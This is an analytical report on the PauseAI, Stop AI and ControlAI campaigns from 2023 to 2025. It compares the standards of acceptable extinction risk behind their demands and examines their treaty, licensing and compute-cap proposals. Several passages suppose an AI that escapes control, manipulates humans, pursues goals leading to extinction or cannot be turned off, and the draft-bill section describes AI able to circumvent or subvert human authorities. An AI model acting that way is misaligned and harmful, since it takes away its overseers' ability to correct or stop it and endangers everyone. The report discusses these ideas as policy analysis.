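# How campaigns to pause or stop AI describe unacceptable extinction risk, 2023–2025

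## Who are the campaigns, and what would count as demanding zero risk?

Since 2023 several campaign groups have asked governments to pause, ban or tightly regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear it could cause human extinction. PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI are among the best known. The groups differ over tactics, which systems to halt, and how long a halt should last.

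Groups that fear extinction from AI may differ in how much risk they would accept. Someone who says "stop, this could kill everyone" may mean that no chance of extinction is worth taking, however small. Or they may mean only that today's chance is far too high, that nobody has checked how high it is, or that a company has no right to take that chance on everyone else's behalf. These claims lead to different policies, and a slogan rarely makes clear which one its author means.

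### The three groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He put his job on hold to do it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group has since become a network of national chapters, with a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI holds demonstrations, lobbies politicians and forbids its protesters to break the law. Its main demand, according to PauseAI's *FAQ*, is that governments ban the building of stronger general-purpose AI until developers can make it "provably safe" and it is under democratic control.

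Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two launched Stop AI in 2024, though a Stop AI press release (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. Its members have barricaded the entrances of OpenAI and deliberately risked arrest. The AI newsletter Transformer ranks it as the most radical of the groups in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI.

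ControlAI campaigns by briefing legislators, drafting bills and buying advertising rather than by protesting in the streets. It formed in October 2023, just before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. Its advertising for the summit included a hired blimp. Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, which Transformer describes as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up. Its main demand, according to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, is a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, but the statement it asks British parliamentarians to sign is milder.

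### From the open letter to the end of 2025

The movement dates from the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, according to Morgan (2026) in the magazine *UnHerd*, and it inspired PauseAI's name. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. PauseAI protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May. A week later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners have relied on that statement ever since because it showed the companies they oppose publicly conceding the danger.

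PauseAI held protests in several countries on 21 October 2023 and another at Bletchley Park on 1 November. ControlAI, then only weeks old, was campaigning in London at the same time. It could cite a YouGov poll, which *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported, in which 60% of British respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI had not yet narrowed its work to extinction, and from December 2023 to June 2024 it also ran its *Campaign against Deepfakes*, which sought a ban on fake voices, images and videos of real people.

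In early 2024, the future founders of Stop AI had not yet split from PauseAI. On 12 February, PauseAI protested at OpenAI's San Francisco office with a group called No AGI, and named Kirchner as co-organiser. In May, PauseAI co-ordinated protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul. By October, the split was complete. An organiser announced in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that members would block the company's gate, return after each arrest, and continue until a court held them on remand. In November, ControlAI began systematically briefing British lawmakers, and it now says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians.

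In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters at OpenAI's doors, while PauseAI demonstrated around the Paris summit. In June PauseAI held its biggest protest up to then, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In September Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Morgan reports that he had already left Stop AI amid internal disputes. In October people ranging from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed a new open letter, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence. In November Stop AI expelled Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted its new leader, Matthew Hall, and OpenAI locked down its offices over fears of an attack. Hall had already begun to broaden the group's message beyond extinction.

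The campaign for a ban reached legislatures soon afterwards. ControlAI's British statement had 125 parliamentary supporters by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that politicians in Britain and the United States were pursuing bills against superintelligence in September. ControlAI had drafted the British bill.

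### The terms

*Extinction risk* here means the probability that AI causes the death of all humans, so a war that killed half of humanity would fall outside the definition. *p(doom)* is a person's informal judgement of how likely a very bad outcome is. The term often refers to extinction but may also cover outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship run by machines. A p(doom) of 20% therefore does not necessarily mean a 20% risk of extinction. According to PauseAI, estimates by AI safety researchers range from 2% to 97%.

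*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. Stop AI's definition is more demanding: an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain. But its proposed ban would cover much more than AGI, starting with any model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all domains, but ControlAI's British bill defines it by what it could do to a government. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. An AI that outthought every human but had no such power over the state would escape the ban. The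 definition matters for the question of zero risk because the ban would apparently cover an AI that had this power even if the chance of its ever using it were minute.

A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train an AI system. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a threshold for extra duties, whereas exceeding a cap would be illegal. Regulators like to count compute because they can do it before anyone has built the system. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises regulators to use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A campaign that proposes a compute cap therefore still hasn't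 specified how much risk it would accept.

### Five positions on acceptable risk

Regulators in other fields have long had to say how much risk is too much. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Other rules set no number, but may require an operator to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, or to get the agreement of the people exposed to it. Koessler and colleagues, who collect these examples, note that the choice of rule can reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely make explicit. The same is true of protest movements, and at least five such viewpoints can underlie a demand to halt AI.

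The *zero-risk standard* holds that any extinction probability above zero is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. American food law once had a similar rule in the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals, however low the dose or probability. The clause did not cover additives that nobody had yet found to cause cancer.

The *proof standard* holds that development must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. It mainly concerns the *burden of proof*, the rule that determines whether developers must show safety or regulators must show danger. People who invoke the standard often don't say how much doubt may remain. "Provably safe" could mean shown to be safe as an engineer shows a bridge is safe, which leaves a little doubt, or proven like a mathematical theorem, which is supposed to leave none.

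Under the *threshold standard*, development may go ahead if the risk is below some level, which the campaigner either states or leaves to an authority to set. The more modest *present-risk claim* is that the risk as people now estimate it is too high. It leaves open whether a lower risk would be acceptable.

The *consent objection* is about who takes the decision: companies may not impose a risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came close to it in February 2026 when he accused governments of letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Morgan quotes him. (Russian roulette also carries one chance in six, so the image makes a present-risk claim at the same time.)

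Five hypothetical AI systems, all planned but not built, can show how far apart these positions are. In this example, everyone agrees on the extinction risk that each of four systems would pose over its lifetime: 10%, 1%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion. Nobody knows the risk of the fifth. With about eight billion people alive, the four known risks equal 800 million, 80 million, 800,000 and eight expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born.

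| Position | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk standard | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, if uncertainty counts as risk |
| Proof standard | Forbids | Forbids | No answer until "safe" has a meaning | No answer until "safe" has a meaning | Forbids |
| Threshold standard, with the line at 1 in a million | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | No answer |
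| Present-risk claim, if today's risk is 10% | Forbids | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Consent objection | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent | Forbids without consent |

All five positions forbid the 10% system, at least until people consent to it. A campaigner who believes the real risk is about 10% could therefore hold any of them and call for a halt, and the call alone would not show which one. The positions differ only on the cases on the right-hand side of the table, which a campaigner who thinks the danger is large and close has little reason to discuss.

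Nearly all of these standards have trouble with a system whose risk is unknown. A strict zero-risk standard forbids the system, because a person who does not know the risk cannot honestly put it at zero. A version that applies only after somebody has found a danger gives no verdict. The threshold standard needs an estimate to compare with its limit, and without one it needs a separate rule about the burden of proof. This is the realistic case for advanced AI. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that, for now, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. The proof standard is designed for unknown risks, but it is vague about how much risk is acceptable, which the threshold standard specifies.

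The threshold row depends on where the line is drawn, and 1 in a million is only an illustration. If everybody dies, each person's risk of death equals the extinction risk. A regulator who applied the British nuclear figures, looked only at individual risk and treated the whole risk as falling within one year could find the 1-in-10,000 system right at the limit and the 1-in-a-billion system well within it. But regulators often set separate, stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which, under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, a yearly probability of 1 in a billion is unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and only 1 in 100 billion is accepted. Even the safest of the four known systems fails by that measure, because it puts eight billion lives at stake instead of a thousand. A person who forbids all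 four could therefore still be applying a threshold, though a very strict one.

The period matters as well. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is per hour, and a machine that ran continuously at that risk would reach roughly 1 in 114,000 over a year. Anyone who calls a probability acceptable has to say whether it covers an hour, a year or the whole future, and p(doom) figures often lack a stated period.

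People who object on grounds of consent disagree about whose consent counts, which the uniform entries in the consent row do not show. If every person on earth must agree, a single refusal blocks both the 1-in-a-billion system and the 10% one. The objection then works like a zero-risk standard, though for a different reason. If a parliament may agree on its citizens' behalf, the objection would allow even the 10% system once parliament had voted for it, though someone who holds this view may still find that risk appalling.

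People can also hold several of these positions at once. PauseAI, for example, wants AI to be provably safe and under democratic control, which combines a proof standard with something close to the consent objection.

### Three tests for a campaign text

Campaign literature seldom discusses hypothetical systems with agreed probabilities, so readers have to infer a campaign's position from its texts, and three tests help them do so.

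The tiny-risk test is whether the halt would end if the risk were shown to be tiny, as with the 1-in-a-billion system. A text that calls for a halt "until" some condition is met at least allows for an ending. A demand for a permanent ban seems to rule one out, but campaigners could have either of two reasons for making it. They might reject the 1-in-a-billion system even if the figure were established beyond dispute, which is a zero-risk standard. Or they might accept such a system but believe that nobody could ever establish the figure. The second reason is a claim about evidence, though in practice it leads to the same ban. The distinction matters most for Stop AI, whose case for permanence relies heavily on the impossibility of proof.

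A zero-risk standard excludes benefits by definition, whereas a risk threshold usually takes them into account. Greater benefits can justify a less strict limit, and maritime regulators have even calculated how much social benefit outweighs the risk of one death. A text that says the gains from superintelligence are too small to justify the danger implicitly allows that larger gains might. It matters which benefits the author has in mind, however. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* praises specialised AI for what it does for science and medicine, but this doesn't show a willingness to trade those gains against the risks of superintelligence, because they come from different systems. Not mentioning benefits is also weak evidence of a zero-risk standard, since leaflets leave out a great deal.

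The existing-systems test is whether a campaign applies its standard to AI already in use. Nobody can demonstrate that today's chatbots have exactly zero chance of contributing to human extinction, even indirectly. A zero-risk standard that counted uncertainty as risk and was applied evenly would therefore require taking them off the market. PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal, and says it does not think current models are an existential threat. Either it puts their risk at exactly zero, which would be a bold claim, or it tolerates a small risk. Stop AI wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models, which fits a zero-risk standard better. But this does not prove that Stop AI holds that standard, because the group also objects to these models over lost jobs, deepfakes and the use of artists' work without permission.

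The answers also depend on whose words the reader is testing. Official texts (proposals, published answers to common questions and draft bills) deserve the most weight, especially the bills, because a court might one day have to apply their wording. Leaders' statements come next. They show how the people in charge think, but opinion articles and placards have to be short and striking, so they tend to leave out conditions. In a 2024 documentary, Elmore held up a sign that read "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", according to Goldman. In its FAQ, PauseAI looks forward to provably safe AI, which is hard to reconcile with the sign. Even taken literally, the sign is not evidence of a zero-risk standard, because someone who is sure that a machine would kill everyone can oppose it without having any view on small risks.

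Individual supporters speak for themselves, not for the campaigns. At a London march that Pause AI UK organised in 2026, a 33-year-old who gave his name only as Chris wanted an "immediate moratorium" until people could train the largest systems safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. That is a proof standard and matches PauseAI's official position, but a different demand from him would not have committed PauseAI to it. A man later accused of trying to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Those messages do not commit PauseAI either, and it says he was never a member.

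Stop AI parted with both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, so their statements from before the split are evidence of what the group wanted at the time, while later ones are evidence only of their own views.

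## What must be true before PauseAI's pause would end?

PauseAI's pause has no fixed length and would last until certain conditions are met. PauseAI has worded those conditions in at least six ways, some much harder to meet than others. The main text is a proposal in a version dated 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024). In its first sentence, PauseAI asks for a pause on training any systems stronger than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control.

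### A licensing system with a very high bar

PauseAI wants governments to create the pause through a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations. It also urges individual countries to pause immediately, especially the United States (or even California alone), because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it doesn't expect any country to stay paused for long while its rivals continue developing AI.

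The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would test models before approving their release and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. It would also have to approve every new training run above a certain size, for which PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A billion is a low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion in 2019.

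PauseAI sets a second, much higher threshold for systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system crosses it if it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or if people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The treaty would then allow the training only if the system's safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI includes the capability limit because better data or algorithms can make a small model dangerous, according to its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. It concedes that this limit is tricky to enforce, since it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before training.

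PauseAI does not assign anyone to declare the pause over, and its two main phrases suggest different endings. "Until we know how to build them safely" refers to general knowledge, and once that knowledge existed, the pause would presumably lift for everyone. The guarantee, however, applies to one training run at a time. PauseAI also wants the agency to be able to approve certain larger runs during the pause so that researchers can learn from them. The pause might therefore end gradually rather than on a particular date, as the agency licenses individual runs.

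PauseAI offers the approved runs as its answer to the common objection that researchers need to build powerful systems to learn how to align them, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people intend. But the agency may approve a larger run only "if we can assure their safety". If researchers can learn how to assure a larger system's safety only by training it, the agency can never approve the run. PauseAI suggests that in the worst case, people could try to augment their own intelligence with other technologies. That is a weak answer to what may be the most likely reason for the pause to continue indefinitely. The exception works much better if "assure" means something less than proof, such as good reasons to think that a slightly larger model is harmless.

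If the standard for safe AI were never met, the pause would continue and its restrictions would also have to expand. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting progress in computer chips and restricting the publication of new training algorithms, using methods like those they use against illegal pornography. PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough against countries that break the treaty, though military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

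### How the text changed

PauseAI revised the proposal on 4 February 2025 but kept the conditions for ending the pause. The new version asked for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems". It replaced GPT-4 as the threshold with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold hardly changed. Because three AI summits had produced nothing binding, PauseAI also called for a new treaty-making process that would be faster than the usual one and that no single country could veto.

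In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the public statement that its supporters sign, because some people took it as a prediction that safety would come quite soon. More than 700 people had already signed, and PauseAI offered to remove the name of anyone who objected. It said its position had not changed, and a build of its website from around February 2026 still described the proposal as a "temporary pause". The edit looks like a clarification, as PauseAI called it, rather than a step towards a permanent ban.

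In the newsletter that announced the edit, PauseAI also reported the release of GPT-5. A limit at GPT-4's level had once been just above existing AI, but it was now well below the best models. PauseAI can still say that almost all existing AI would remain legal, because its proposal has no clause withdrawing models already in use. The odd result is that OpenAI could apparently keep selling GPT-5, while a competitor training an equally capable model would need a guarantee of safety that OpenAI never had to give.

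PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a second route to a pause besides a treaty, through the supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. It would lobby these companies and the governments with power over them. Such a pause might have no agency and no agreed conditions, and it could end whenever the company or government behind it changed its mind.

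### The wordings side by side

| Wording | Where PauseAI uses it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| "know how to build them safely" | PauseAI's proposal, first sentence | Developers have a method that works |
| "can be guaranteed" | PauseAI's proposal, on training | Somebody can vouch for a particular system before its training |
| "provably safe" | PauseAI's FAQ | Developers can prove safety, in some unspecified sense |
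| "broad consensus" | PauseAI's page on how a pause might go wrong | Enough people agree that developers have a safe method |
| No "dangerous capabilities" | PauseAI's proposal, on deployment | A finished model cannot do certain things |
| "democratic control" | PauseAI's proposal and FAQ | No single company or country controls the system |

Knowing how to build something safely is the loosest of the technical conditions, since a sound method can still fail occasionally. A guarantee sounds stricter, but its value depends on who gives it. Proof seems stricter still, but in a list of possible regulations in *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, PauseAI writes that proof of safety "may include formal proof of alignment", which implies that formal proof may not be required.

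Expert consensus that a method is safe is different from proof that it is. Experts could agree and be wrong, or a researcher could have a valid proof that most of her colleagues had not yet accepted. PauseAI doesn't say whose agreement counts or how broad it must be. Another version of the same page asked only for a "good enough consensus", but on the harder question of whether developers could align AI however powerful it became. PauseAI also seems to treat consensus and proof as the same condition. It first says that the pause should last until there is a broad consensus, and a few lines later that development should resume once provably safe AI is possible. This is a reason not to read too much into the word "provably".

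The deployment condition is the strangest of the six because it concerns what a model can do, regardless of its goals. PauseAI's examples of dangerous capabilities are manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code. Any superintelligence could do all three, however well aligned. Read literally, the condition would let a company train a provably safe superintelligence but forbid anyone to use it. PauseAI can't have meant this, since the same proposal discusses who should control such a system after deployment. The condition would also apply to much less capable models such as GPT-4, which can write code.

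PauseAI leaves the list of dangerous capabilities to future standards and independent testers, who could set a threshold for each capability. It adds that governments shouldn't rely entirely on such tests. A model that passes could still have a dangerous capability that the testers missed.

### Who controls a safe machine

PauseAI would require strong democratic control even of "controllable, safe AI" before ending its pause, because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control. A company might prove that its superintelligence would always obey it and could never escape. That would remove the extinction risk from a runaway machine, but PauseAI would still object because the company would control the superintelligence. This condition also addresses dangers other than extinction, since an obedient superintelligence could make its owner a dictator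 while leaving everyone alive.

Because the condition mentions countries, even an American government takeover of the company with the full approval of Congress would not meet it. PauseAI also does not propose handing all AI development to one world organisation, which it fears would be a "single point of failure". It says governments should discuss any joint project together once they have paused and are no longer racing. The remaining option is some form of shared control, which PauseAI has not yet described.

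Vinje (2025), also speaking for PauseAI, describes the condition differently. *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* told signatories that the pause should last until people can build advanced AI systems safely and "govern them in a way that benefits everyone". A monopolist that shared the benefits widely could meet this governance condition without anyone else's permission.

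Because of the political condition, PauseAI's pause could continue after the extinction risk had fallen to one in a billion, or even to zero, if voters still had no say. The length of the pause is therefore only a limited guide to PauseAI's view of extinction risk.

### What PauseAI would let through

PauseAI says that most future AI models would remain legal, and that it isn't targeting narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It deliberately avoided defining "narrow" because, it argues, a powerful model built for one job may pick up more general abilities. A very good image generator, for example, might learn to produce pictures of working computer code. Whether a model is covered depends instead on the three limits on size, compute and capability. A large enough medical system would therefore need a guarantee like any other model, but PauseAI counts on nearly all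 narrow models being small.

PauseAI concedes in its FAQ that most of the next general models probably won't be an existential threat either. It still wants to stop them because it expects that one eventually will be if companies keep building more powerful systems.

A zero-risk standard is compatible with describing the models that PauseAI wants to stop as "probably not a threat." If most of them are harmless but one may not be, and nobody can tell which, a person who accepts no risk has to forbid them all. So does a person with quite a relaxed threshold. Suppose one in fifty of the next models would kill everyone and developers couldn't identify it beforehand. Each new model would then carry a 2% extinction risk, equal to 160 million expected deaths, and regulators in other industries don't allow anything close to that.

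PauseAI's tolerance of current models is much harder to reconcile with a zero-risk standard that counts uncertainty as risk, because it rests on a judgement that could be mistaken. The new agency would likewise approve models below the GPT-4 line based on tests that PauseAI considers insufficient alone. PauseAI therefore demands a guarantee for models above the line but accepts an informed opinion for those below it, which makes sense for someone who believes the risk is negligible below the line and possibly enormous above it, but not under a zero-risk standard.

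PauseAI also says that governments could pause AI too early. If they did so before the risks were large enough, people would miss out on AI's benefits, and "we need to balance the risks with the costs of pausing". It argues for acting now because the chance of AI causing catastrophic risks soon is "already large enough". This is a nearly explicit present-risk claim, since "large enough" implies that a smaller chance would not have justified a pause.

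PauseAI also worries about pausing for too long. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was among the first to raise concerns about AI, fears that people might become so afraid of it that all AI development becomes taboo. PauseAI takes up his point and adds that humanity might meanwhile face other existential risks that AI could have helped it avoid. Anyone who argues this is weighing one extinction risk against another, and might have to accept a little risk from AI to avoid the others.

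However, PauseAI weighs these costs and benefits only in explaining when a pause should start. Its conditions for ending the pause cover only safety and democratic control. Taken literally, its position is that a pause should begin once the risk passes some threshold and end only with a proof of safety. A sensible reading is that a large enough risk shifts the burden of proof to developers. But PauseAI never says whether the costs of pausing would count again if safety researchers got close to a proof and could go no further.

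PauseAI writes that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that in that case governments should never allow the training of such systems. This doesn't clarify what counts as solving the problem. Suppose researchers showed that no method could remove the danger completely, but had one that cut it to one in a billion. Under PauseAI's wording, the problem could be considered either solved or unsolved. The clause would rarely matter in practice, because the pause continues for as long as the problem is unsolved, whether or not it can be solved.

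### PauseAI US and "Pause World"

In a September 2024 funding request, PauseAI US (2024) referred donors to the same proposal for the concrete steps. But the group's own slogans are looser. It demands a pause "until it is safe to proceed", according to Idealist's *PauseAI US*, a profile on a website for nonprofits. That wording could allow a small, known risk. In an advertisement for local organisers, PauseAI US called for a treaty against smarter-than-human AI "until we know how to make it safe". That is a narrower target, since a model can be far more capable than GPT-4 without being smarter than people. The group also wanted federal and state safeguards for frontier AI in the meantime, which suggests it expected some frontier development to continue.

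It has worked on at least one measure that puts a price on risk. Elmore, in *AMA*, an online question session to raise money, mentioned a plan for a ballot initiative on strict liability, under which developers would have to pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. Companies could still take risks under such a law if they were willing to pay for the results. (Nobody could sue after an extinction, so this would be a poor substitute for a pause.)

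Elmore states the group's aim more fully in a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*. The aim is a pause that lasts until "representative oversight" is in place and developers can safely go further. These two conditions are close to PauseAI's, although overseeing a technology is a weaker requirement than controlling it.

Elmore's essay on what she calls "Pause World" describes what should happen during the pause. She suggests that a body like the United Nations could oversee the treaty, with the democratic powers negotiating with the others. In her view, even a treaty between the United States and China alone would represent the world's people better than the present race does. Her standard for managing a pause is lower than the strong democratic control that PauseAI requires for owning a superintelligence.

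A pause would also give scientists time to catch up. Elmore argues that peer review is so slow that academic papers generally cover models at least a year old, and that most people who do keep up work for the AI industry or depend on it. If companies stopped training ever larger models, independent researchers could study the existing ones and a legitimate scientific consensus could form. This suggests that PauseAI's "broad consensus" should include independent researchers.

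Elmore doesn't promise that the pause would ever end. She asks whether alignment is possible at all, or whether AI will have to stay "below a certain line forever", and on what principle anyone could draw it. A permanent line would still permit all AI below it. She also wants people to work out whether it is ethical to use AI that may be sentient, how they will live if nobody needs their labour, and how much inequality a society can take. An AI system with no chance of causing extinction could still raise all of these problems.

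## Why does Stop AI want a permanent ban?

Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it is sure that nobody will ever learn to align a powerful AI. PauseAI concedes only that this is possible. Stop AI makes its case in two short paragraphs of its written proposal. The proposal is undated, but it mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so this version is from December 2024 or later.

### The argument in four steps

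Stop AI does not number its steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. An AGI might come to want something that leads to human extinction, much as humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.
2. No experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever.
3. Without proof that it will stay safe forever, benefits such as curing cancer or fixing climate change do not justify building it.
4. Therefore nobody should ever build it.

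Stop AI's opening claim is only that extinction is possible, which many people who oppose a ban would accept. The comparison with other species shows that one species can destroy another without hating it. The comparison is loose, though, because humans design AI, whereas dodos had no part in making the sailors who landed on Mauritius.

Stop AI is right that no experiment can show AGI will stay safe forever, but the same is true of bridges and vaccines, because every experiment lasts a limited time under particular conditions. People use them anyway, partly because they can close a bridge that starts to crack. Stop AI gives its best reason for treating AGI differently much later in the proposal, where it writes that "there is no turning off a superintelligence". If that is right, there might be no survivors to learn from the first serious failure. If people could reliably switch the machine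 off after a year, they would only need evidence that it was safe for that year. Stop AI's case for requiring safety forever therefore depends on its claim that a superintelligence can't be turned off, which it doesn't argue for.

Evidence can also come from mathematical proof. A programmer can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it, and PauseAI's hope for "provably safe" AI may include proofs of that kind. Stop AI's four steps don't address this possibility. The group had tried to rule it out in October 2024, when it announced a blockade of OpenAI and claimed that nobody could prove an AGI safe "experimentally or mathematically". Remmelt Ellen, then one of its organisers, explained the mathematical part of the claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. A proof would need a sound model of how a machine that rewrites itself affects the whole world around it over time,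 and in his view nobody can make one. This is a serious difficulty for any proof about the real world, but Stop AI left it out of the later proposal.

The claim about benefits matters most for the question of zero risk. Stop AI does not say how likely extinction must be to outweigh a cure for cancer. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, while an AGI with a one-in-a-billion extinction risk would cause eight expected deaths. By Stop AI's wording, it would still be wrong to build that AGI to cure cancer.

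Stop AI weighs harm against benefit when the harm is less than extinction. It would ban AI that misclassifies people, for example in insurance claims, only in fields where the harm exceeds the benefit. Stop AI explained why it treats extinction differently in a press release of 24 July 2025, calling it an "irrecoverable disaster" and putting "the burden of proof regarding absolute safety" on developers. Because extinction is irreversible, the limit on its risk should be very strict, but that doesn't justify a limit of zero. Governments that keep nuclear weapons already accept some chance of an irreversible disaster.

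### From "nobody can prove it" to "never"

Stop AI needs two further premises to justify a permanent ban: that only proof is enough, and that proof will never be possible. If proof were only missing today, the sensible demand would be to wait for it, as PauseAI proposes.

Stop AI can be confident that the proof will never arrive because it asks for experimental evidence about an unlimited future, which no amount of research could supply. If it asked instead for good evidence that the risk over the next thousand years was below one in a billion, that might be just as unattainable in practice, but somebody would have to study AI to show this. The ban is therefore permanent mostly because of the standard Stop AI has chosen, rather than anything it has learned about AI.

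The proposal contains a better argument for acting quickly. Stop AI admits that it may be wrong to expect AGI within a year or two. If five years pass without AGI, "then that is fine", but if people wrongly expect a long wait, everyone could die. This reasoning doesn't require certainty, and it is a decent case for stopping now. But it assumes that a mistaken halt would do little harm, which may be true of a five-year halt but is much less plausible for a permanent one.

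Stop AI's official wording requires "absolute safety", which would rule out an AGI even if everyone agreed that its risk was one in a billion. In October 2024, Ellen took a softer position, writing that people should not develop AGI without a sound way of showing that it won't eventually kill them, or at least a guarantee that the long-term risk is "below some reasonably tiny % threshold". He would in principle accept a small risk, but he supports the same ban because he thinks no AGI could ever meet that threshold. The group's official texts, the proposal and the press releases, include no such threshold.

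### What governments would have to destroy

Governments would have to destroy existing general-purpose models, shut down all work on new ones, and disband any company devoted solely to making them. They would also track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. Stop AI sets the limit at GPT-4's level because a model that capable can learn tasks nobody programmed it for, which could "in principle" allow it to automate AI research and improve itself.

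Stop AI would, "as a start", destroy every neural network (the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI) that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. It expects better algorithms to make that limit obsolete, so it proposes a cap of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, which is ten trillion times lower.

Stop AI seems not to have noticed how low this is. It describes the lower cap as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and gives Watson's power as 80 teraFLOPs. But that figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap is a total. The mistake is like comparing a car's top speed with the length of a journey. Dividing the cap by the speed gives the time Watson would need to reach it:

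10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>13</sup> per second) = 0.0125 seconds, or an eightieth of a second.

Watson would need about 4,000 years to reach the higher cap. If Stop AI had in mind about an hour of Watson's work, the lower cap should have been nearly 300,000 times higher.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. Under the lower cap, a developer could train a model of one billion parameters, the size at which PauseAI would start requiring approval, on fewer than 170 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. Stop AI says the cap would still permit "some innovation" in specialised tools, but the cap would almost certainly outlaw the networks now used to read medical scans, translate text and recognise speech. It would also be hard to enforce, since a recent smartphone can perform a trillion operations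 in about a second.

Stop AI knows that society depends on some of these networks. It suggests phasing them out slowly to prevent infrastructure from collapsing, but in the same sentence decides that a swift cap would be better because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". Collapse is the lesser harm, but a swift cap could well cause it, whereas a speech recogniser is extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Someone who compares only the two outcomes, and ignores how probable each is, will accept any lesser harm to remove any chance of extinction. This is the closest Stop AI comes in the proposal to applying a zero-risk standard to AI already in use.

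Even so, it does not apply the standard all the way down. Networks below the cap could stay without anyone proving them safe forever, because Stop AI judges that they are at "a safe distance" from general-purpose AI, "at least for a little while". Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, the group answers: "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." (It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but for reasons other than extinction.)

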